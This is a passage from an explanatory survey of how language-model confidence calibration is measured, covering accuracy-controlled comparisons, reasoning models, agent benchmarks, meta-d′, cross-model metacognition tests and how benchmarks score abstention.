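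right answers: *a*ᵥ / *a*ₛ

wrong answers: (1 − *a*ᵥ) / (1 − *a*ₛ)

Reweighting C's answers can lower its accuracy from 80% to E's 60%. Each right answer gets a weight of 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 and each wrong one 0.4 / 0.2 = 2, so C's 80 right answers count as 60 and its 20 wrong ones as 40. C's ECE then becomes 0.35, the same as E's.

The shared-pool comparison pools both models' answers to a question and asks each model how likely each answer is to be correct, so both models judge the same answers. This can show whether a model favours its own answers, but it also changes the task, because users normally see a model's confidence only in its own answer.

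Yang and colleagues recommend reweighting by default and using the shared-outcome comparison as a check. In their data, the two methods led to the same conclusion about whether to overturn the original ranking in 79% of cases.

### How often rankings reverse

A ranking reversal occurs when the model with the better raw score has the worse score after accuracy control. Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without extended thinking, provides an example. These are its results for stated confidence on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU knowledge test:

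| Measure | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.9% | 85.6% |
| Raw ECE | 0.251 | 0.126 |
| ECE after reweighting | 0.251 | 0.261 |
| ECE on shared outcomes | 0.114 | 0.127 |
| ECE on the shared pool | 0.191 | 0.163 |

Thinking halves the raw ECE, but this advantage mostly disappears under both reweighting and the shared-outcome comparison. Reweighting lowers the thinking mode's accuracy to 70.9%. The shared-outcome comparison instead raises the non-thinking mode's accuracy, because it mostly removes questions that only the thinking mode got right. The published figures imply an accuracy of about 85% on the remaining questions. Under both methods, the two modes' ECEs are within 0.013 of each other, so the result is a tie rather than a reversal, with thinking slightly ahead on the shared questions.

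The rate of reversals varied with the confidence method, the metric and the kind of control. It ranged from 0% to 53% (8 of 15 comparisons) for pairs of models that differed in size. For pairs that differed in reasoning, it reached 65% (13 of 20) when confidence came from agreement among ten samples and the models judged a shared pool.

Yang and colleagues also found that the ranking by ECE stayed the same under all three controls in only 28.3% of 120 combinations of confidence method, model pair and question set. However, this count gives each ranking three chances to reverse and includes differences as small as those for Qwen3-8B. The researchers therefore resampled the questions 2,000 times to estimate the uncertainty, and counted a reversal only if the raw and controlled differences had opposite signs and were both clearly different from zero. By that standard, at least one control reversed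 the ranking in 25.8% of combinations for ECE and 37.5% for the Brier score.

Reversals were much more common when the models' accuracies differed by more than 10 points, but they did not become steadily more common as the gap widened further. Some large calibration advantages remained substantial after reweighting. On MMLU-Pro, the raw ECE for stated confidence was 0.288 lower for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 than for the 8-billion-parameter version, and reweighting reduced this difference to about 0.17.

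The study covers only open models, so the size of the effect in closed frontier models is unknown. Yang and colleagues did not test whether the controlled rankings predict which model's confidence is more useful for deciding when to abstain or ask for help. Some entries in their tables look like copying errors. For instance, the larger Llama model has identical raw scores for stated confidence and P(True) on the LiveBench reasoning problems.

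### What reweighting does to a calibrated model

A simple test of reweighting is to apply it to a perfectly calibrated model. The following calculation is not from Yang and colleagues' paper. A hypothetical model A answers 100 questions and gets 60% right. It gets 45 right of the 50 it answers with a confidence of 0.9, and 15 right of the 50 it answers with a confidence of 0.3. To compare A with a model that is right 40% of the time, reweighting gives each of A's right answers a weight of 0.4 / 0.6 = ⅔ and each wrong answer a weight of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5.

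| A's confidence | Right, after weighting | Wrong, after weighting | Accuracy, after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 7.5 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 10 | 52.5 | 16% |

A now appears overconfident in both groups, by 0.10 and 0.14, and its ECE rises from 0 to 0.125.

A confidence of 0.9 can be calibrated only for a particular mix of right and wrong answers. Reweighting makes wrong answers more common but leaves the model's confidence in each answer unchanged. Yang and colleagues state that this assumes the spread of confidence among right answers, and among wrong ones, would stay comparable if accuracy changed. That may not be true of real models. OpenAI's o3, for example, stated much lower confidence on Humanity's Last Exam than on easy problems.

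Reweighting can therefore favour a model with less reliable confidence. Suppose model F gives every answer a confidence of 0.45 and gets 40% right. Its raw ECE is 0.05, against 0 for A. After reweighting to F's accuracy, A has an ECE of 0.125, so F appears better calibrated. Yet A's confidences were exact before reweighting, and F's are slightly wrong and can't help find errors because they are all the same. The result also depends on the target accuracy. Reweighting F to A's 60% raises F's ECE to 0.15, and A appears better calibrated. The Brier score still favours A at 40% accuracy, with 0.16 against 0.2425 for F.

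Accuracy control measures how confident a model is when its answer is right and when it is wrong, but not whether users can trust its stated confidence. A user deciding whether to act on an answer given with 90% confidence needs to know how often such answers are right. The raw calibration error on similar questions is the relevant measure for that. Accuracy control helps researchers determine whether more parameters or more reasoning changed a model's confidence or only made more of its answers correct.

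### Other ways to match accuracy

An evaluator can also equalise accuracy by giving the stronger side harder questions, which can greatly change the results. On translations of the same questions, Grimbly's seven models had an ECE 0.19 higher in African languages than in English. Grimbly then kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy in English fell to the level in the African languages. With accuracy equal, ECE was 0.09 lower in the African languages, because the models answered many of the hardest English questions confidently and wrongly.

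Matching on hard questions also reduced the AUROC gap from 0.22 to nearly zero. But when Grimbly compared questions that were equally difficult in English, a gap of 0.16 remained. Accuracy was still lower in the African languages at almost every level of difficulty, so even that comparison can't separate weaker confidence from harder questions. Grimbly recommends reporting both the raw gap and the gap adjusted for difficulty, and naming the questions and difficulty score used for the adjustment.

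Regression can also adjust for differences in accuracy. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) fits one regression predicting calibration error from language, AI model and confidence method, and a second that adds accuracy. Higher accuracy was associated with lower calibration error, but language remained a significant predictor after the adjustment. This approach assumes that accuracy has a linear effect on the score. By Yang and colleagues' formulas, that is true of the Brier score when models differ only in accuracy, but for ECE the models must also be overconfident in every bin.

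### Whether reasoning models are better calibrated

On questions that require a lot of reasoning, reasoning models' stated confidence is usually closer to their accuracy, but much of the improvement comes from higher accuracy. On factual questions, where reasoning changes accuracy much less, the evidence conflicts.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable results for reasoning models. It compares six reasoning models with non-reasoning models built on the same base, all with about 32 billion parameters, on six sets of 1,000 questions. The models chose one of ten confidence ranges, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of the 36 pairings of reasoning model and question set, the reasoning model was better on every calibration metric, including AUROC. The evidence may be less varied than this count suggests,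 because the main tables give identical results in every column for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode.

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found large gains on mathematics, science and logic problems but smaller gains, or even losses, on factual questions. The table shows selected results from both studies, with the non-reasoning model's figure before each arrow and the reasoning model's after it. R1-Distill is a version of Qwen2.5 trained on reasoning written by a larger DeepSeek model. AIME is a mathematics competition, and the other four sets consist of factual questions.

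| Study | Models | Questions | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill | AIME | 10 → 66 | 0.752 → 0.240 | 0.695 → 0.813 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill | SimpleQA | 5 → 7 | 0.623 → 0.702 | 0.615 → 0.611 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill | FreshQA | 35 → 36 | 0.438 → 0.483 | 0.732 → 0.769 |
| Zeng and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | FreshQA | 52 → 54 | 0.356 → 0.299 | 0.740 → 0.767 |
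| Yoon and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill | TriviaQA | 72 → 73 | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| Yoon and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill | NonambigQA | 52 → 49 | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| Yoon and colleagues | GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | NonambigQA | 64 → 57 | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.643 → 0.721 |

On AIME's reasoning-heavy questions, accuracy rose by 56 points and ECE fell by 51. If both models were overconfident in every bin, average confidence rose only from about 85% to about 90%, so ECE fell because accuracy increased.

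Yang and colleagues' tables show the same pattern more broadly, with stated-confidence results for four models, each with less and more reasoning, on three sets of reasoning problems. More reasoning gave a lower raw ECE in all 12 comparisons but a higher reweighted ECE in 10 of them. As Model A shows, reweighting to a lower accuracy can make even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident, so the higher reweighted ECE does not make the reasoning versions less trustworthy. A user who asks this kind of question still gets confidence numbers that are closer to the truth. The results do suggest that raw ECE fell because the models made fewer mistakes, with little sign that they were more cautious about the ones that remained.

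*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) compares reasoning models with non-reasoning models of the same architecture and size. The tasks, such as multiplying matrices, have long answers that a program can check piece by piece. Reasoning models had a lower expected calibration error (ECE). In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, the share of correct pieces in their answers explained the improvement. Reasoning had no significant effect on ECE beyond that (p = 0.567), although this result can't rule out a small one.

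Yoon and colleagues chose the factual question datasets TriviaQA and NonambigQA because reasoning does little to improve accuracy on them. On NonambigQA, GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than GLM-4, which should have raised its ECE. Its ECE was lower instead, so the difference in accuracy cannot explain its better calibration.

The calibration of the same pair of Qwen models nonetheless improved in one study and worsened in the other. This may be partly because SimpleQA is far harder than the datasets Yoon and colleagues used, and partly because Zeng and colleagues calculated ECE only from questions that a model attempted. At the 32-billion size, the non-reasoning model left 2,492 of the SimpleQA and FreshQA questions unanswered, while R1-Distill left only 76, so their ECE scores come from different sets of questions.

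Yang and colleagues' raw results are closer to Zeng and colleagues'. On TriviaQA and FreshQA, more reasoning raised the ECE of stated confidence in six of eight comparisons, although it raised accuracy in all eight. Yang and colleagues asked for confidence in a separate request after the answer, whereas Yoon and colleagues asked for it in the same response. No study has tested whether this difference explains the conflict.

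The best evidence that reasoning can itself improve calibration comes from Yoon and colleagues' experiments with R1-Distill. They had GPT-4.1 cut the passages of the model's written reasoning where it explored alternatives or backtracked, leaving a direct path to the answer, and then asked R1-Distill for its answer and confidence again. On TriviaQA, accuracy stayed at 73% but ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.161. Removing only the passage where the model assessed its own confidence raised ECE to just 0.063. They also gave GLM-4, a non-reasoning model, three examples of exploratory reasoning. Its ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, while its accuracy rose by less than two points.

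These experiments avoid the confound because they hold accuracy nearly constant. They show that stated confidence responds to signs of doubt in the preceding text. The evidence on discrimination, or whether the doubts appear on the right questions, is less consistent. Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" worsened R1-Distill's calibration, raising its ECE to 0.109, but improved its discrimination, raising its AUROC from 0.782 to 0.837.

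Reweighting cannot change AUROC, so the rise in discrimination on AIME, from an AUROC of 0.695 to 0.813, is not an automatic result of having more right answers. It may still depend on which questions the models got wrong. Grimbly found that AUROC tends to rise with accuracy across models and languages.

In all three exceptions in Yoon and colleagues' study, the non-reasoning model had the higher AUROC on multiple-choice questions. The study found that non-reasoning models tended to state 95% confidence if the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% if they had to pick the closest one. Yoon and colleagues call this an unearned advantage, but when a model can't find its answer among the options, that is good evidence of a mistake, so lowering its confidence gives the user useful information.

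Amit and colleagues found the opposite effect on discrimination, with reasoning lowering AUROC by a relative 23% on average. They relied mainly on token probabilities, which reasoning tends to make less informative. *The Cost of Reasoning* reports a similar split for calibration in models that answer questions about images. Reasoning worsened the ECE of answer probability in most settings, but improved the ECE of agreement between samples in all 16.

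Making a reasoning model think for longer does not reliably improve its calibration. Yoon and colleagues forced models to continue by adding the word "Wait" and found no consistent gain. In *ConfidenceBench*, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. ffrench-Constant and colleagues interpret the lower scores as better calibration with more reasoning, but they did not control for accuracy, so better answers could account for some or all of the improvement.

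*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) reports that longer reasoning made Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash more overconfident on statements from climate reports. Its overconfidence grew from 6 to 21 points as its reasoning budget rose from 0 to 384 tokens. However, the model had to predict how confident experts were in each statement, so the result does not show how well it judges its own answers. *QuantSightBench* (2026) found that more reasoning generally improved the calibration of the ranges models gave when forecasting quantities, though GPT-5.1 improved little.

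## Whether knowing one's errors is separate from general capability

A model can be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones without knowing anything about itself in particular. If it gives 95% confidence to a one-step sum and 30% to an olympiad problem, its discrimination will look good, but anyone could give similar numbers after glancing at the questions. To find out whether a model knows anything about its own errors, an evaluator has to check whether its confidence predicts them better than another model's confidence or each question's average difficulty does.

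A model that improves at everything may also improve its calibration score, so a better score does not necessarily show that the model has become better at recognizing its errors in particular. A rough check is whether calibration scores differ between models in ways that accuracy does not explain.

### How closely calibration scores follow accuracy

In 2024, Ren and colleagues correlated accuracy with two scores across dozens of language models and 44 image classifiers. They reversed both scores so that higher was better.

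| Score | Chat models (MMLU) | Base models (MMLU) | Image classifiers (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMS calibration error | 20.1% | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| Brier score | 95.5% | 98.6% | 98.5% |

They regard a correlation below 40% as low, while the capability benchmarks in their study had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. By the 40% threshold, RMS calibration error measured something distinct from accuracy, but the Brier score measured nearly the same thing as accuracy.

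Ren and colleagues split the Brier score into calibration error and a "refinement" term, which equals uncertainty minus resolution in Murphy's decomposition. The refinement term shrinks as a model approaches 100% accuracy, regardless of its calibration.

A calculation for four-option questions makes the effect visible. Ren and colleagues' version of the Brier score averages the squared errors over all the options. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model always gives its favourite option a probability *q* and divides the rest equally among the other three. Its expected score is

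Brier = ¼ × (1 − *q*² − (1 − *q*)²/3)

The score is 0.188 at 25% accuracy, 0.167 at 50%, 0.104 at 75% and 0.047 at 90%. The calibration error is zero in all four cases, so the whole improvement comes from accuracy.

The uncertainty term in the Brier score for a single confidence rises with accuracy until accuracy reaches 50%. A more accurate model could therefore get a worse Brier score on a benchmark as hard as Humanity's Last Exam.

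Ren and colleagues conclude that the Brier score is suitable for comparing ways of correcting a single model but misleading for ranking different models. They recommend RMS calibration error for both purposes. However, the low correlations they report come from multiple-choice questions, and a later evaluation of agents found different results.

### Princeton's evaluation of agents

Agents are models that use tools, such as a web browser, to carry out multi-step tasks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 agents on Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). The underlying models came out between March 2024 and May 2026.

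The agents attempted each of two benchmarks five times. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and an agent succeeds if it leaves the booking database in the correct state. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24. When agents lost marks because the answer key was wrong, they looked more overconfident than they were.

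After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100 with the full record of its work in view. HAL reports three scores based on these ratings: 1 − ECE, AUROC and 1 − Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but stagnated or even declined on GAIA.

Three models illustrate the pattern. The GAIA figures come from the *Benchmark* page for GAIA on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). The other figures come from HAL's page *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku. The calibration column shows ECE, converted back from HAL's calibration score, so lower is better.

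| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| GAIA | GPT-5.2 | 33.2 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| GAIA | GPT-5.5 | 62.8 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| τ-bench | Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| τ-bench | GPT-5.2 | 60.3 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| τ-bench | GPT-5.5 | 79.5 | 0.11 | 0.72 |

From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, ECE fell on both benchmarks, while AUROC rose on τ-bench and fell on GAIA. The most accurate of the 15 agents on GAIA (79.2%) had the lowest AUROC (0.57).

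Calibration can improve while discrimination declines. In an invented example, an old agent states 90% confidence on 50 tasks and gets 30 right, then states 70% on another 50 and gets 10 right. Its accuracy is 40%, its ECE is 0.40 and its AUROC is 0.71. A new agent states 90% on 50 tasks and gets 45 right, then states 80% on the other 50 and gets 35 right. Its accuracy is 80%, its ECE is 0.05 and its AUROC is 0.66. The two agents have similar average confidence, and the new one is better calibrated because its accuracy is closer to that confidence. However, its confidence scores are slightly worse at distinguishing failures from successes.

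Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the type of task explains the difference between the benchmarks. τ-bench allows a limited set of actions, and the simulated customer's replies may give the agent clues about whether it has succeeded. An agent gets fewer such clues on the open web.

The AUROC figures have two weaknesses. Twenty-six tasks is a small sample, even with five attempts at each. HAL's published formula also gives no credit when a success and a failure have the same stated confidence, while the usual definition gives half. If the software follows the published formula, an agent that repeats a few round numbers will score too low, and one that always states the same number will score 0 instead of 0.5. Claude 3 Haiku's 0.41 on τ-bench may therefore reflect repeated values rather than a tendency to be more confident when it fails.

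A newer test comes from HAL's figures for 15 agents on GAIA. Accuracy has a correlation of 0.77 with both the calibration score and the reversed Brier score, and −0.32 with AUROC. With so few agents, the AUROC correlation is compatible with no relationship (its 95% interval runs from about −0.71 to 0.23).

The high correlation for calibration contradicts the pattern in Ren and colleagues' data, but an overconfident agent's ECE falls as its accuracy rises if its confidence stays the same, which explains the correlation. If Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5 were both overconfident throughout on GAIA, then both averaged about 75% confidence (their accuracy plus their ECE), although one was right 13% of the time and the other 63%. Calibration error is therefore separate from capability only among models whose confidence does not simply stay high. Accuracy-controlled evaluation (ACE) addresses the same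 problem for pairs of models.

Accuracy does not explain all differences in calibration, though. Four agents got between 30% and 35% of the GAIA tasks right, but their ECEs ranged from 0.19 for GPT-5.2 to 0.40. Rabanser and colleagues see the improvement in calibration as a sign that later stages of training have reduced overconfidence. GPT-5.2's low ECE fits that explanation, but higher accuracy alone could account for the difference in calibration between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5.

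The summary score for predictability on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* has a related flaw. Rabanser and colleagues describe their reliability metrics as independent of raw accuracy, but this score is just the Brier score, which depends partly on accuracy. The tracker also lists calibration and AUROC separately, and these are more informative.

### Meta-d′: discrimination relative to task performance

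AUROC depends on the quality of the evidence behind the answers, though not directly on how many answers are right. Psychologists studying human confidence ran into this problem and turned to signal detection theory, which models decisions between two alternatives.

Suppose a person must say which of two faint patterns appeared on a screen. On each trial the person gets a noisy impression, which the theory represents as a number. The numbers for each pattern form a bell curve, and the distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called *d*′ ("d-prime"). The person picks the pattern whose curve is centered closer to the number, and should be more confident the further the number is from the midpoint between the two centers.

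An ideal observer of this kind, with no preference for either pattern, is right 69% of the time if *d*′ is 1 and 84% of the time if *d*′ is 2. The AUROC of its confidence is about 0.66 in the first case and 0.80 in the second. The observer uses its evidence perfectly both times, so its AUROC rises because the patterns are clearer, not because it has better self-knowledge. This is why Servajean and Servajean warn that a difference in discrimination between two agents may be only a by-product of a difference in task performance.

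The psychologists Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau proposed a correction in 2012. They asked what *d*′ an ideal observer would need for its confidence to separate right from wrong answers as well as the real person's does. The answer is meta-*d*′. Because it is in the same units as *d*′, the two can be divided, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the name of the result as the M-ratio:

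M-ratio = meta-*d*′ / *d*′

An M-ratio of 1 means that a person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well as their *d*′ allows. A person with a *d*′ of 2 whose confidence has an AUROC of only 0.66 has a meta-*d*′ of about 1, and so an M-ratio of about 0.5, which means that their confidence rating does not reflect much of the evidence that guided the decision.

Several researchers have applied meta-*d*′ to language models. Cacioli's *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) cites 2025 work by Steyvers and Peters. *Rescaling confidence* used the measure to compare scales on which models state their confidence. Cacioli calculated M-ratios for four small open models answering trivia questions but later withdrew those results.

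The objection that led to the withdrawal applies to most language model benchmarks. Meta-*d*′ requires a choice between two alternatives, which a model doesn't make when it answers an open question. Cacioli had treated "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives. That means *d*′ and meta-*d*′ both come from the same table of confidence and correctness, so their ratio is close to 1 whatever the model does. The remaining differences mostly reflected whether confidence varied more among right answers or among wrong ones. Cacioli cites a 2025 assessment by Dobromir Rahnev that reaches the same conclusion for tasks with more than two options. Meta-*d*′ is therefore better suited to true-or-false questions than to trivia or four-option tests.

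Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with a measure from information theory:

information captured = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

The denominator, the entropy of correctness, is how uncertain we are about whether an answer is right before we see the model's confidence. The numerator is how much of that uncertainty the confidence removes. The ratio is 0.30 for the invented model A, which is right 60% of the time overall, 90% in one group and 30% in the other. It is 0 for model B, which gives every answer the same confidence.

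The four real models ranged from 0.151 to 0.300 on TriviaQA, with confidence taken from token probabilities. The most accurate model, Gemma-2, had the least informative confidence, and the least accurate, a base version of Llama 3, had the most informative. The rank correlation between accuracy and information was −0.80 on TriviaQA but 0.00 on a second set of questions. The −0.80 is weak evidence of a relationship, because a third of all possible orderings of four models would give a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative.

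All four models' confidence was least informative on science and technology questions. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, more clearly separated the ability to answer correctly from the ability to recognize errors. As the temperature rose, accuracy fell for every model, but confidence stayed about as informative for three of them.

The new measure only partly replaces meta-*d*′. It adjusts for the share of right answers but not for the strength of the evidence behind them, so a model with better evidence can still score higher even if its metacognition is no better. It also ranked the four models in the same order as AUROC.

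### One model's confidence against another's

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) directly tested whether a model's confidence is specific to that model. They use "individuated metacognition" to mean the ability to judge which questions one can answer, in a way specific to oneself and without first trying to answer them. The results they call "calibration" measure discrimination.

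Researchers gave 20 models from seven developers between 421 and 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks: SQuAD (general knowledge), MMLU-Pro, LegalBench, two sets of mathematics problems (MATH and Omni-MATH) and SciCode (scientific programming). For SQuAD, they removed the encyclopedia passages that normally come with the questions. Before each model answered, they asked it a yes-or-no question, such as whether it could answer without the passage. On every benchmark except LegalBench, they also asked models that had answered correctly with full information whether they could have done so without the extra material.

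Moran and Whiting first looked for a pattern common to all the models' yes-or-no judgements. Ordinary correlation is unsuitable for this. If one model says yes to the easiest 80% of questions and another to the easiest 40%, their answers have a correlation of only 0.41, even though they agree perfectly about which questions are harder. Moran and Whiting therefore used tetrachoric correlation, which would be 1 in this example. It treats each yes as a sign that a hidden continuous signal has passed that model's own threshold.

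Moran and Whiting then broke the table of correlations into independent factors. On SQuAD, a single factor accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence. The models largely rated the same questions as hard and differed mainly in how readily they answered yes. The median correlation of this readiness between benchmarks was about 0.5. MMLU-Pro and LegalBench also had strong common factors. The mathematics and programming results did not fit the method's assumptions, and Moran and Whiting treat them as exploratory.

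Performance had a common factor too, which accounted for about 68% of the variation on SQuAD. Questions' positions on the confidence and performance factors had a correlation of 0.59. This fell to 0.23 when Moran and Whiting kept only questions on which the models disagreed, with 10% to 90% of the models confident and 10% to 90% correct. On Omni-MATH, the correlation fell from 0.43 to 0.08. Removing the extremes weakens almost any correlation, which explains part of the drop.

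Moran and Whiting's main test compared models in pairs to see whether a model that predicts it can answer a question is more likely to be right than one that predicts it cannot. They measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if differences in confidence always match differences in performance and 0 if they are unrelated. The average τ was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MATH.

For comparison, they kept each model's link between confidence and correctness but randomly matched one model's questions with another's. In most cases this gave a higher τ than the real data. Comparing two models on the same question cancels any information about its difficulty that their confidence shares, and random matching prevents this. The gap suggests that most of the information in the models' confidence was common to them.

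Differences in overall accuracy and confidence could explain even the small real values. Pairing a strong, confident model with a weak, cautious one tends to produce a positive τ, even if neither model's confidence depends on the particular question. When Moran and Whiting kept only pairs with similar accuracy, the effect disappeared on every benchmark except MATH.

On MATH, the effect came from pairs of one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model, with a median τ of 0.129. When asked whether they could solve a problem, reasoning models had often solved it before answering. Moran and Whiting exclude this from their definition of metacognition, whereas Yoon and colleagues count confidence that draws on written reasoning as an ability of reasoning models. The distinction hardly matters to a user, since confidence based on an attempt can still be useful. It does affect the cost of choosing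 a model by asking several for their confidence, because the work would be done several times.

A further experiment used AUROC to measure how well different signals predicted which questions a particular model answered correctly. One signal was the model's own confidence, measured as its share of yes answers in 20 samples. Another was the consensus, which was the average of the single judgements from all the models. Moran and Whiting also trained two simple classifiers. One used features of the question's text, such as its length, and the other added features of the model's reasoning about its confidence, such as how many times it wrote "maybe".

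| Benchmark | Model | Own confidence | Consensus | Question text | Question and reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.662 | 0.788 |
| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.634 | 0.703 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.635 | 0.706 |
| SciCode | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.543 | 0.539 |
| Omni-MATH | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.564 | 0.619 |
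| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.536 | 0.657 |
| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.502 | 0.683 |

The consensus did better than the model's own confidence in six of the seven rows and about as well in the other. Even the question's surface features did at least as well as the model's confidence in three rows. The model's confidence did better than those features in the other four, so there it reflected more than the features alone.

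The consensus result is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it may seem. Averaging over 20 models cancels many individual mistakes, while repeatedly sampling one model preserves the mistakes it makes consistently. A model's confidence could therefore be less accurate than the consensus and still contain some information that the consensus lacks. A more direct test would check whether adding the model's own confidence to the consensus improves the prediction. The classifiers also had the advantage of learning from labelled examples.

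The yes-or-no format is another limit. A model that was 95% confident on one question and 60% confident on another would answer yes to both, which hides the kind of difference the study was looking for. Removing background material may also have made some questions ambiguous. Training might change the result. Moran and Whiting cite 2025 work by Binder and colleagues in which fine-tuned models predicted their own behaviour better than outside observers did.

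The study also provides little evidence about a model's confidence in an answer it has just given, which is what most benchmarks collect. Its second set of judgements came after the model had answered, but they covered only correct answers and were about whether the model had needed the extra material. A model's answer and reasoning can contain clues to a mistake, and no other model has seen those clues. For example, the larger model in Finlay and colleagues' CALIBER experiment could hardly tell which trivia questions it would get wrong until it had answered them.

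## Benchmarks that let a model decline to answer

A model can also reveal how confident it is by declining to answer. A benchmark that accepts "I don't know" doesn't need the model to state its confidence as a number, but its designers have to decide how to score an abstention relative to right and wrong answers. Most leaderboards score an abstention the same as an error, so a model that always guesses will beat an equally knowledgeable model that abstains when it is unsure.

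### Why guessing wins when abstention scores zero

Ordinary accuracy scoring gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that abstaining is never the best choice under this rule, whatever the model believes. Suppose a question has *N* possible answers and at least one of them is correct. The model's probabilities that each answer is correct must add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a probability of 1/*N* or more. Giving that answer earns an expected score of at least 1/*N*, while abstaining earns 0. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has an expected score of 1/365, which is higher than the score for "I don't know".

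This problem will persist in better models, because there will always be facts they have not learned. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower limit on the errors of a model that has only been pretrained to predict text. In a simplified setting where the facts follow no pattern, the model's rate of false statements is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts seen once estimates how many were never seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because the training text repeats them many times.

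The limit assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match the training text overall. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would make no false statements, so later training can in principle teach a model to abstain. But accuracy scoring gives developers a reason not to train models this way.

### Penalties for wrong answers

The usual remedy is to subtract points for errors. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right can expect

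*p* − (1 − *p*)*L* = (1 + *L*)(*p* − *t*), where *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*)

This is positive only if *p* is above *t*, so the model should answer above that threshold and abstain below it. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75, and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. With no penalty the threshold is 0, so the model should always answer.

Giving partial credit for abstaining has the same effect as penalizing wrong answers. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention *t* and a wrong answer 0, subtracting *t* from every score and dividing by 1 − *t* changes the scores to 1, 0 and −*t*/(1 − *t*). A model that gets 75% credit for "I don't know" should therefore make the same choices as one that gets no credit for it but loses 3 points for each error.

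The four invented models show what the rule measures. A and D give the same answers, but A's confidences are 0.9 and 0.3, and D's are 1.0 and 0.6. B's confidence is always 0.6, and C's is always 0.95. The table shows each model's average score per question if it answers whenever its confidence is above the threshold.

| Model | *L* = 0 | *L* = 1 | *L* = 3 | *L* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 |
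| B | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 |

With a penalty of 1, A answers only its confident half and earns 45 − 5 = 40 points on 100 questions. D is 60% confident in the other half, so it answers those questions too, gets 15 right and 35 wrong, and loses 20 points on them. With a penalty of 3, the threshold for answering is 0.75, so both models answer only the confident half and get the same score, although D is still overconfident.

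C scores best at a penalty of 1 because it is the most accurate. At a penalty of 9, it still answers every question and loses an average of one point per question.

### How popular benchmarks treat "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues checked how four prominent leaderboards score uncertainty: HELM Capabilities, the Open LLM Leaderboard, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Together they use ten evaluations, nine of which give essentially no credit for abstaining. SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 programming problems, scores an admission of uncertainty the same as a faulty fix.

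The one partial exception is WildBench, in which language models grade responses to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, guessing may score higher than declining to answer. The grading instructions give 3 or 4 points to a response that does not help the user in a meaningful way, which could include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to a fair response with factual errors or hallucinations.

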